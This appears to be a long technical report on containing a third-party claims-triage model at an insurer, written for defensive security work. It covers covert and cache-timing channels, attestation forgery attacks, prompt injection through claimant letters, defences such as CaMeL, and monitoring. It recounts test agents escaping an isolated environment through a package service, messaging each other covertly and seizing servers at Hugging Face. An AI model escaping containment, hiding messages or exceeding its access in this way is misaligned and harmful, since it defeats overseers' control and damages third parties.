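**Caches in a model server** can leak one customer's prompts to another, even if the attacker has no special hardware. Many servers save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning get a faster answer. If two companies share a server, one could send a guess such as "Claim by Maria Jensen for water damage", and an unusually fast reply would suggest that someone had recently sent the same words. The operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but then customers no longer benefit from one another's saved work. Putting the server in a stronger virtual machine would not help, because both customers use the same program inside it.

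### How much of this applies to the insurer

In a public cloud, an attacker may be able to rent the space next to a victim. On the insurer's own cluster, the insurer runs all the programs next to the model. To send data through a covert channel, the model would need a cooperating program among them that could measure the signal and pass the message on. That program could be a second supplier's model or a compromised payroll program.

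A single bad program could spy on payroll, but it would have to read a clock and run its own measurements. Weights can't do this by themselves because they only turn an input into an output, but the loading code or the serving program could. An insurer that has removed unnecessary code and serves the model with its own software has therefore made these attacks much harder, though a flaw in that software could still allow them.

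The length signals also matter less here than for a chatbot. The triage model always answers with one of eight short labels, so its output length reveals almost nothing, though the length of a claim might reveal a little about the accident.

Ordinary access is a greater danger than covert channels. If the model's server can open the customer database directly, an attacker who controls the server can copy every record over the network in minutes. The insurer should block this direct access before it spends money on defending against timing channels.

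### The insurer's partition

**Compute.** The insurer could give the model a full virtual machine with a whole GPU, on a server that does not run payroll or the customer database. The model would then share neither a kernel nor a memory controller with those systems. This option leaves the most hardware idle. If the model takes one second per claim, it finishes the day's 10,000 claims in under three hours, and the GPU is idle for 88% of the day.

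The insurer could reduce that cost in two ways. It could process all claims in one nightly batch, then erase the GPU's memory, restart the GPU and let other programs use it, but claims would wait up to a day for a label. Or it could use a MIG partition with a seventh of the GPU. If each claim then took seven seconds, a day's claims would take about 19 hours. The insurer would have to accept the leaks between partitions, which seems reasonable if the other partitions run its own low-risk software, and less so if they run another outside model with internet access.

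**Storage.** The model needs read-only access to its own files and some temporary space. It should have no access to the cluster's shared file system. To stop the model from carrying information from one claim to the next, as in the first leak on Lampson's list, the insurer can clear the server's saved results after each claim and erase the temporary space after each batch. This makes the server slower because it must reload the common instructions for every claim. The insurer also needs a second copy of the model's files, which is cheap.

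**Network.** The partition should have no egress, so it can't start a connection to the internet or the rest of the cluster. This includes DNS look-ups, because the names being looked up can carry data. The gateway opens the only connection, sends a claim and collects the label. Staff then have to carry updates in and error reports out by hand, and the supplier can't log in to fix a fault, so a repair that once took an hour might take a day.

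**Service accounts.** A service account is an identity that a program uses to prove what it may do. Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, gives programs a credential for such an account by default. The triage model doesn't need to instruct the cluster, so the insurer should switch that credential off. The gateway needs an account that can read new claims and write labels but can't read payroll or change a customer's bank details. Setting up and reviewing narrow accounts takes staff time, and a missing permission can stop the service until someone finds it.

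**Secrets.** Database passwords and encryption keys should stay with the gateway or in a separate store that the model can't reach. Even the slowest channel in the table could send a key in seconds, so limiting the channel's speed is not enough to protect keys. The gateway can also remove names, account numbers and other details the model does not need, but the insurer should check that this does not make the labels less accurate.

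The gateway is now part of the trusted computing base, so it should be small enough for someone to review in full. For each claim, it should accept exactly one of the eight labels and discard anything else. A label can carry at most three bits (2³ = 8), so 10,000 claims a day can carry at most 30,000 bits, or 3,750 bytes. The fastest MIG channel would carry that much in under four seconds.

The model's response time could also carry information. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into such a channel. The gateway can do this by releasing each batch of labels at a fixed time, even if the model finishes early. Urgent claims then wait as long as the others, unless the insurer pays adjusters to handle them without the model.

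## Evidence that a partition holds

The insurer's partition is so far only a design. Before real claims go in, someone has to show that the machines behave as designed, and show it again after staff patch or reconfigure them.

### Six kinds of evidence

The evidence at the top of this table establishes the least about how the insurer's own partition behaves.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it assumes | When it goes stale |
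|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A company's controls, or one version of a product, met a published standard | The auditor examined the parts that matter here, set up in a similar way | When the audit period ends or the product changes |
| Configuration review | The settings, as written, block every unwanted connection | The software enforces its settings, and the reviewer saw all of them | At the next change, perhaps the same day |
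| Remote attestation | A particular machine started with particular software | The hardware's signing key is still secret | When the machine restarts or its running software changes |
| Penetration test | Skilled testers with a set amount of time and access did not get out | Real attackers are no more capable or patient | At the next change or the next newly discovered flaw |
| Leakage measurement | A particular signal carried a certain number of bits per second | The tester sent data as efficiently as an attacker would, under realistic load | When the hardware, drivers or neighbouring programs change |
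| Mathematical proof | No sequence of inputs can break a stated property | The mathematical model matches the machine | When the code changes or an assumption turns out to be false |

The insurer can't just pick the strongest kind of evidence, because each kind establishes something different. A proof about an operating-system kernel would not reveal that an administrator left a route open between the model and payroll, but a configuration review could find it in minutes.

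A penetration test is conclusive only when the testers break out of the partition, for example by reaching payroll, which proves that the partition does not hold. If they fail, the strength of the evidence that it holds depends on their skill and where they started. Testers who begin outside the insurer's network learn little about what the model could do from inside, so the insurer should have them start in the partition with full control of the model's server program.

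A leakage measurement has a similar limit, since a cleverer way of sending data might carry more. Take the covert channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built between GPU partitions, which carried 8,500 bits per second with errors in a fraction e = 0.015 of the bits. If the errors are random and affect zeros and ones equally, the rate after perfect error correction is

8,500 × (1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)) ≈ 7,500 bits per second.

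That result comes from one method, so the insurer can treat it as a minimum for what an attacker could do on the same hardware, but has no measured maximum.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software is running on a machine. It is central to confidential computing, in which the processor protects a program's memory even from the operating system and the cloud provider's staff. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On current servers, a TEE often holds a whole virtual machine, using technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

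Suppose the insurer rents a server for the triage model and wants to send claims only to the virtual machine it approved. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe how TDX measures and reports on a virtual machine. With a key service added, the process would run as follows:

1. **Measurement.** When the host creates the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module hashes its components. Registers also record software that loads later. If a register holds r and the next component has the hash m, the new value is H(r ‖ m), the hash of the two joined together. Software can add to the register but can't choose its value, so a changed component or a different order gives a different result.
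2. **Signed report.** The insurer's key service sends a new random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. The virtual machine puts that number and a hash of its own public key into a request. The processor authenticates the resulting report, and a separate Intel program signs it with a certified key.
3. **Comparison with expected values.** The key service checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, then compares the measurements with a list. The insurer can produce the list by building the virtual machine's image itself. If the supplier built the image, the insurer needs a build attestation to learn what the hash stands for.
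4. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the service encrypts the key for the model's files and the claims so that only this virtual machine can read it. If anything differs, it sends no key, and the files stay encrypted.

Because the GPU works outside the processor's protected memory, some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can produce their own signed report on their firmware and security settings. The virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted connection before it sends any weights or claims. The insurer's key service should require both reports.

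### What a valid report leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the approved software started, but not that the software is harmless. If the approved image contained the repair-garage backdoor, its measurement would still match and its signature would still be valid.

The report also covers only the moment of measurement. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving program could replace the weights afterward, and later reports would still show the original ones. Their system, EVOLVE, is meant to address this by checking the program's writes to memory and its indirect function calls, then including in the signed report whether the requested model ran without a violation. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Those measurements did not include language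 models, and EVOLVE still would not show whether a model's labels are right.

Confidential computing keeps the host out of the virtual machine, but the main concern here is a malicious program inside, which can still use any connection the virtual machine has. The insurer might gain more by putting payroll in a trusted execution environment. A model that escaped and took over payroll's host could then stop payroll from running, but could not directly read its protected memory.

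### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections by placing a small device between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, announced in October, works on DDR5, which the newest servers use.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to how current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can notice when a value recurs. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers used such repetitions to build a dictionary that maps ciphertext back to data.

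Most seriously, an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports on Intel's systems and then forge those reports. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine. An attacker could read every claim while falsely attesting that the approved image is running in a protected environment.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating-system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Intel replied that its products are still not meant to resist such physical attacks. AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

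The underlying weakness remains in 2026. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips that uses only software, without physical access, to extract the secret seed behind the key that signs attestation reports.

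A locked server room does not fully protect the insurer. An attacker could extract the key from their own machine, use it to forge a report, and send that report to the insurer's key service. If the service accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, it will send the attacker the keys it holds.

Sakurai's remedy, TEE Anchor, makes the key service also check who manages the machine. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. During attestation, the key service compares that identifier with the one the processor's maker certified. A forged report from another machine will not match, even if it carries a valid signature, because the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar mechanism for its own processors, and AMD offers one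 intended for cloud providers. None of these protects against someone who can tamper with the organisation's own machines, so an insurer that rents servers still has to trust the provider's staff and the security of its building.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence of inputs, which no test can. The best-known example for partitioning is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA proved correct in 2009.

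A specification defines what each request to the kernel should do, and a proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. A computer program checked every step of the proof. The result rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of a memory area.

Later proofs concern separation itself. One shows that no step of a running program changes an object the program has no authority to modify, directly or through others. If payroll's memory were such an object, the triage model could not change it. Another proof establishes a form of noninterference for systems with fixed partitions, and a third connects the C code to the compiled program on certain processors.

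These theorems have assumptions that matter on a shared cluster:

- The hardware must work as its description states. The proofs do not cover a faulty processor or an attack on its memory.
- The original correctness proof trusts the code that starts the kernel and some short routines in assembly language.
- Devices that access memory directly, such as GPUs, must be trusted or confined by hardware that the administrator has configured correctly.
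- Timing channels are outside the noninterference proof.
- The permissions must match the insurer's intentions. If an administrator gives the model access to payroll, the kernel will enforce that decision perfectly.
- Programs that run on the kernel can still have flaws of their own, including a graphics driver or the insurer's gateway.

The insurer's cluster runs Linux, so none of this applies to it directly. Replacing the operating system that payroll runs on would be a large project, but seL4 could run a small gateway machine.

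Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day per line of C. The developers attributed about 11 of the 20 person-years to seL4 itself and the rest to reusable tools and methods.

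### How AI changes the cost of a proof

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times as many lines as for seL4, though length is a poor measure of difficulty.

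AI is well suited to writing these proofs because a small program can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People then no longer need to write or even read most of the proof.

The properties are narrower than seL4's, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they concern whether test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, which few company servers use. Most use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a checked proof covering the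 behaviour of a complete x86 Linux program.

Neither result shows that a cluster keeps its tenants apart, but together they suggest that proving a property of the insurer's gateway could soon be practical. Someone would still have to state the right property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models have become the bottleneck. If the insurer proved only that the gateway "writes only one of the eight labels", the gateway could still write a valid label on the wrong claim. The property should also require the gateway to write the label only on the claim that it sent, and to change nothing else.

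### When partitions failed

In July 2024, the security company Wiz published the results of what was in effect a penetration test of SAP AI Core, a service where companies train and run AI models on SAP's shared cloud. Starting with a training job that any customer could run, Wiz's researchers reached other customers' private files and cloud credentials, which disproved the claim that customers were separate. They could also alter software images that SAP stored internally, and they gained administrator rights over the service's cluster. SAP fixed the flaws before publication, and Wiz reported that no customer data had been compromised.

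A year later, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. A malicious container could take full control of its host, including other tenants' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Test results can go out of date quickly. An insurer whose containers passed a penetration test in June 2025 had a publicly known hole in July, although nothing on its cluster had changed. The toolkit accepted a setting it should not have trusted, so a proof that it never crashes would not have ruled out the flaw either. In the insurer's design, a container that escaped this way would reach only the rest of the model's virtual machine.

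The most serious case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it did not yet know who was running the agent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and some had looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so it relied heavily on the partition to contain them.

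OpenAI described the setting as a "highly isolated environment". The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran internally. That service could reach the internet, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that there had been warnings for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
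|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over the package service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after blocking the known weaknesses |
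| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the package service again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the breach |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, took production credentials and got administrator-level access to a cluster. Inside OpenAI, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, though the company says they did not affect customer data.

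A configuration review could have confirmed that the models had no direct internet access. When one agent tried to connect directly on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused it, but the agent went through the package service instead. Showing that the partition held required evidence that the models had *no route* to the internet, including through other programs. Under Lampson's rule, the package service had to be confined or trusted.

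The partition between the agents failed too. Agents on separate tasks used the package service to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery helped the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not understand why this channel mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests without confirming that no other route remained.

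OpenAI responded by removing the package service from that environment and requiring small virtual machines for these workloads. Its report recommends using several independent controls for each security goal and having AI agents continuously try to break a system's guarantees. The triage model is a weaker adversary because it returns labels and has no tools for running commands. But an attacker who took over its serving program could use similar agents, so the insurer should not assume that finding an unknown flaw would take months.

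### An assurance case for payroll

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The insurer must state that claim precisely, for example that *nothing in the triage partition can create, change or delete a payroll record or program, except through the normal business effects of a label*. "The triage model cannot alter payroll" would be too vague, because if adjusters earn a bonus for each insurance claim they handle, the model affects their pay whenever it labels one "send to an adjuster". The precise version does not cover reading payroll data or delaying payroll, which need their own arguments.

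The insurer then lists every route from the partition to payroll and states what must be true of each.

| Route | What must be true | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection from the partition reaches payroll, directly or through another service | Review of the rules, plus automatic connection attempts from a test program in the partition | After every network change, and daily |
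| Gateway program | Whatever the model returns, the gateway writes one of eight labels on the claim it sent | Full code review and hostile test inputs, or a proof | When the gateway changes |
| Gateway's account | The account cannot write to payroll | Attempts to do so on a test copy | When permissions change |
| Files that staff carry out | Nobody opens them as programs on a machine that can reach payroll | A fixed text format and a converter that rejects anything else | When the procedure changes |
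| **Cluster management (weakest link)** | Someone who controls the model's server still cannot administer payroll's servers | Review of credentials, and a penetration test that starts with full control of the model's server | After every change to the management system, and at least quarterly |

The last row assumes that the virtual machine has already failed. The insurer can't prove that its hypervisor has no flaws, so it asks what an attacker could do next. Payroll runs on another server, but the same management system controls both. A credential left on the model's server might let an attacker start programs on the payroll server. This route deserves the most scrutiny because the SAP, OpenAI and Hugging Face cases all involved administrator access to a cluster. Evidence that the route is closed also goes out of date fastest, because staff change permissions often.

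Reducing doubt about the weakest route can help more than eliminating doubt about all the others. As a rough example, suppose the insurer estimates a 1% chance of failure for each of the other four routes and 10% for cluster management. The chance that at least one route fails is at most the sum, 14%, even if the failures are related. Perfect evidence for the other four would lower that limit to 10%, while halving the estimate for cluster management to 5% would lower it to 9%.

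The most direct improvement is to put the model's server in a separate cluster, with its own administrator accounts and no credentials that work on payroll's cluster. Staff then have two systems to patch and monitor. The insurer should still repeat the penetration test from the model's server, because the two clusters may share a login service, a backup system or a software package repository that nobody put on the list.

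## Limiting what the model's outputs can do

The insurer's assurance case for payroll left out the normal business effects of a label, and no partition can limit those. Even if the partition is perfect and every part of the system works as designed, the model can still return "pay without review" for the repair garage's claim, the gateway will write that label, and the claims system will send the money.

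The partition isolates *execution* by limiting the files, networks and programs that the model's software can reach. The insurer also has to limit *authority*, meaning what other systems and people do because of the model's answer. For example, a sandbox that allows email cannot stop an AI agent from putting confidential data into a plausible message (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*).

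Even a model with no backdoor needs limits on its authority, because it can be misled by instructions hidden in content it is only supposed to read. This is called prompt injection. Claimants write much of what the triage model reads, so a letter attached to a claim could include an instruction to label the claim for immediate payment.

### How much an answer can carry

An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. Free text carries at most about 16 bits per token if the model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The insurer's options compare as follows at 10,000 claims a day.

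| Output for each claim | Maximum per claim | Maximum per day | Claims needed to send a 256-bit key | Time to send a million 1,000-byte records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight labels | 3 bits | 3,750 bytes | 86 | 730 years |
| A label and a score from 0 to 100 | 9.7 bits | 12 kilobytes | 27 | 227 years |
| Free text of 500 tokens | 8,000 bits | 10 megabytes | 1 | 100 days |

Adding a confidence score more than triples the capacity. In practice a hidden message would have to be much shorter than these limits allow, because if the model used all three bits of every label for a message, the labels would be unrelated to the claims and adjusters would soon notice.

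A message is a leak only if the wrong person can read it. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored model can leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, its trigger is active, it has the authority to act, there is a permitted way to send the secret out, and someone can receive and decode the result. In the insurer's design, the labels stay in the claims system, so any claim information hidden in them would reach only staff who can already read the claims.

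Claimants learn a little about the output, because a fast payment suggests the label "pay without review". An accomplice could file claims and time the payments to infer their labels, but the insurer clears the model's saved results after each claim, so those labels can't depend on anyone else's claim. The supplier could also see labels if the insurer sent it performance reports listing each claim's label. Daily totals for the eight labels would reveal much less.

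A model that can write free text has more ways to leak data. Matsuoka mentions programs that automatically load images from web addresses in a model's answer. If an address contains part of a customer's record, loading the image sends that part to whoever runs the website.

The number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the damage it can do. In the repair-garage example, three false labels a day carry at most nine bits, yet they cost the insurer €12,000. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a Microsoft system called FIDES, ranks types of output by how much information they can hold. A FIDES policy may let a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text influence an important action, because the text contributes only one bit. This is reasonable when both answers lead to acceptable results. But the garage's owner needs only the one bit that decides whether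 an adjuster looks at the claim.

### Checking an answer before acting on it

**Fixed output formats** limit what the model can express. With constrained decoding, the serving program rules out every token that would break the format at each step, so the model can only output one of the eight labels. An attacker who took over the serving program could switch this off, so the gateway has to check the label again outside the partition. A fixed format keeps out links, commands and persuasive explanations, but it does not ensure that the label is correct.

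**Validation by ordinary code** compares the answer with facts that did not come from the model. The insurer could have its payment program act on "pay without review" only if all of these are true:

- The policy is active and covers this type of damage.
- The claim is for no more than €500.
- The payee has received no more than €2,000 this month without review, including this payment.
- An adjuster has approved an earlier claim from the same payee.

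The program should take the payee and the amount from the insurer's own records, not from text the model wrote. Under these rules, the garage could collect at most €24,000 a year without review, down from €4.4 million. Someone with ten approved garages could still collect ten times as much, and adjusters would have to handle every honest claim above €500.

Payment limits don't protect an honest customer whose claim the model wrongly labels "possible fraud". The insurer can limit that harm by using the label to start a review but never to reject a claim.

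Validation code can also have gaps. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a checker that examined where an agent was sending things by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The checker missed the email tool's fields, which were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A safer checker would list the fields it understands and reject a request that contains any others.

### Giving an agent only the permissions it needs

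Suppose the insurer later wants a claims assistant that can look up policies and email customers about missing documents. This would be an agent, a model that acts through other programs called tools. It can do more than choose from a fixed list of labels, so its permissions matter much more.

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The triage model needs no tools. The assistant needs to read the policy for the current claim and write to the customer's registered address, but it doesn't need to read other policies or make payments. A separate program has to enforce these limits. Matsuoka points out that a list of permissions doesn't guarantee they are enforced if the model interprets the list.

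The enforcing program must also correctly interpret what it checks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault from March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a line joined several commands, the permission check compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands.

The ELBA system has the agent write a short program, which a type checker examines before it runs. To open a file, the program needs a token for the folder that contains it. The agent can pass on a token that covers less of the folder but can't create one that covers more. If each claim had its own folder and token, an assistant that obeyed malicious instructions in a letter still couldn't open another customer's file.

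Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA by forcing the parts of the agent that read untrusted text to carry out any instructions planted in it. ELBA's rules stopped all 735 attacks for each of four models, whereas 114 to 310 attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the model. The rules also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

Least privilege can't separate a harmful action from a legitimate one of the same type. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes the model is compromised and enforces permissions outside it. In one breakdown of its failures, 14 (78%) involved a harmful action of the same type as the user's task, such as changing a scheduled payment. A false payment to the garage is also the same type as a legitimate one, so the insurer still needs the payment rules.

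**Separating private data from the network** removes one of Matsuoka's five conditions. The part of the assistant that reads customer files would have no internet access, and the part that sends email would receive only approved fields.

When a model combines information from several files into one message, a program can track who may read each file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that only people allowed to read every source may read the result. Suppose claims staff and the customer may read a policy, while claims staff and a doctor may read a medical report. Only claims staff may read a summary of both, so the program would block an email sending it to the customer.

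### The Drift theft

The permissions given to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, determined the scale of a large theft in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service use an account on another without the password.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from at least 8 to 18 August, a thief used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data. The thief queried records of customers, users, sales and support cases, then searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's threat researchers knew of more than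 700 potentially affected organisations.

The thief used the tokens to query Salesforce directly, without needing the chat agent to do anything, so a flawless model would not have protected the customer records. Larsen and colleagues also found that the thief had used tokens for Drift's email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so they gave no access to other accounts in the same companies.

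Stolen credentials also contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's test agents ended up with far more access than their task required.

**Short-lived credentials** give a thief less time to use them. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts for this reason. But the Drift thief also took refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. A one-hour limit on access tokens achieves little if a thief can keep renewing them. If the triage supplier needs to examine a faulty claim, the insurer could issue a token that opens only that claim, expires after an hour and cannot be renewed.

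### How CaMeL limits what untrusted text can cause

An agent can misuse even narrow permissions if it follows instructions in a document it reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by choosing the agent's actions before any model reads the document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a claimant's letter and email the summary to the adjuster in charge.

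1. A "privileged" model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a program: fetch the letter, get a summary, look up the adjuster, send the email.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the letter and returns a summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the data against the insurer's rules, such as who may receive a customer's details.

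If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger, the quarantined model may write something odd in the summary. But the model can't add a second email, because the program sends only one.

The letter can still make the summary false. It can also influence which part of the program runs, if the program contains a rule such as "if the damage is minor, approve the claim". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They showed that false information on a screen can make an agent take a harmful path that its own plan allows.

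CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model is trustworthy. A third-party model in that role could have a backdoor that makes it write a harmful program. An insurer using this design should therefore give the supplier's model only the quarantined role. The triage model already has that role, since the gateway runs the same program for every claim (send the claim, collect a label, record it).

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

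Fixing the program in advance makes some tasks impossible, because an agent may discover only after seeing the data that it needs another step. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the lost tasks to this. CaMeL's data rules block other tasks.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work with attacks hidden in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's data rules on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran all 97 tasks with an adapted version of CaMeL and compared it with its own defence.

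| Test | Result for comparison | Result with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial tasks, five models | Same agents without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, two models | 67% and 71% with data rules off | 37.5% for both with data rules on |
| Zhou and colleagues, messaging, four models | 13 to 17 of 21 tasks with data rules off | 4 to 6 of 21 with data rules on |
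| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | 59 of 97 with its own defence | 29 of 97 |
| Foerster and colleagues, operating a computer by its screen | Leading models without CaMeL | Up to 57% of their performance |

CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test. With the data rules on, it also stopped every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. How many tasks it can still complete depends heavily on the model that writes the programs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes published results in which CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 74.3% with o4-mini.

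CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL protected each agent separately, but one agent included text from a database in its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and followed an instruction hidden in that text. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped all such attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average.

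Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, but CaMeL tracks only changes. They built an alternative, Randori, whose tracking rules have a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues consider such cases beyond the scope of any defence that tracks where data came from, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file. This is a serious gap for an insurer, since every claim is a written request for payment.

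Later designs try to keep more of an agent's flexibility. *Kairos* (2026) tested its defence on open-ended tasks and left CaMeL out because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against the defended agent, compared with 37.8% against an undefended one. The defended agent completed almost as many tasks as the undefended one without attacks (51.7% compared with 53.3%), but far fewer during attacks (37.1% compared with 55.5%).

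### Human approval of consequential actions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these make strict defences look worse than they are. The tests count a task as failed when a rule blocks an action, but in practice the agent could ask a person to approve it. Many companies already require approval for every important action. A system that tracks data can ask for approval only when an action breaks a rule. In the researchers' own tests, this cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

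*Flowsh* (2026) is a system that controls the commands an agent runs. When nobody was available to approve blocked actions, its agent completed 58.8% of office-type tasks, 35.3 percentage points below its rate under lax rules.

The scope of each approval also matters. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. A person can approve each job separately or approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. Approving the email saves nine interruptions, but it would also authorise an eleventh instruction the reader had overlooked.

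Having a person approve every output would defeat the purpose of the triage model. If the model labels 4,000 claims a day "pay without review" and an adjuster needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 133 hours, a full day's work for about 18 people. People who approve that many requests also tend to stop reading them, a problem Tallam and Miller call prompt fatigue.

The insurer could instead require approval for claims that fail its payment rules and for a random 5% of the rest. A garage restricted to four payments of €500 a month would have a 19% chance of facing at least one random check in a month, and a 91% chance in a year.

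A random check helps only if the adjuster recognises the false claim. The adjuster should therefore see the original documents and the insurer's own records, and decide before seeing the model's label. Someone who sees "pay without review" first may simply agree with it.

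## Monitoring after deployment

Payment rules and random checks limit what a false label can cost, but the insurer also needs to notice when the model or its software misbehaves. Monitoring means gathering evidence about a system while it is in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why tests before release are not enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and an AI system can respond differently to the same input. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that best practice for monitoring is still at an early stage.

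Monitoring can prevent harm only if a person or automated system acts on the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review.

### What the insurer can watch

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Model on the insurer's cluster | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | The serving program opens a file or starts a program it does not need | Available | Only the provider has them |
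| Network traffic | Something in the partition tries to reach another machine | Available | Only the insurer's own connection to the provider |
| Outputs | Invalid labels, or too many of one label | Available | Available |
| Internal activations | Patterns that ordinary claims do not produce | Available if the weights are readable | Only the provider has them |
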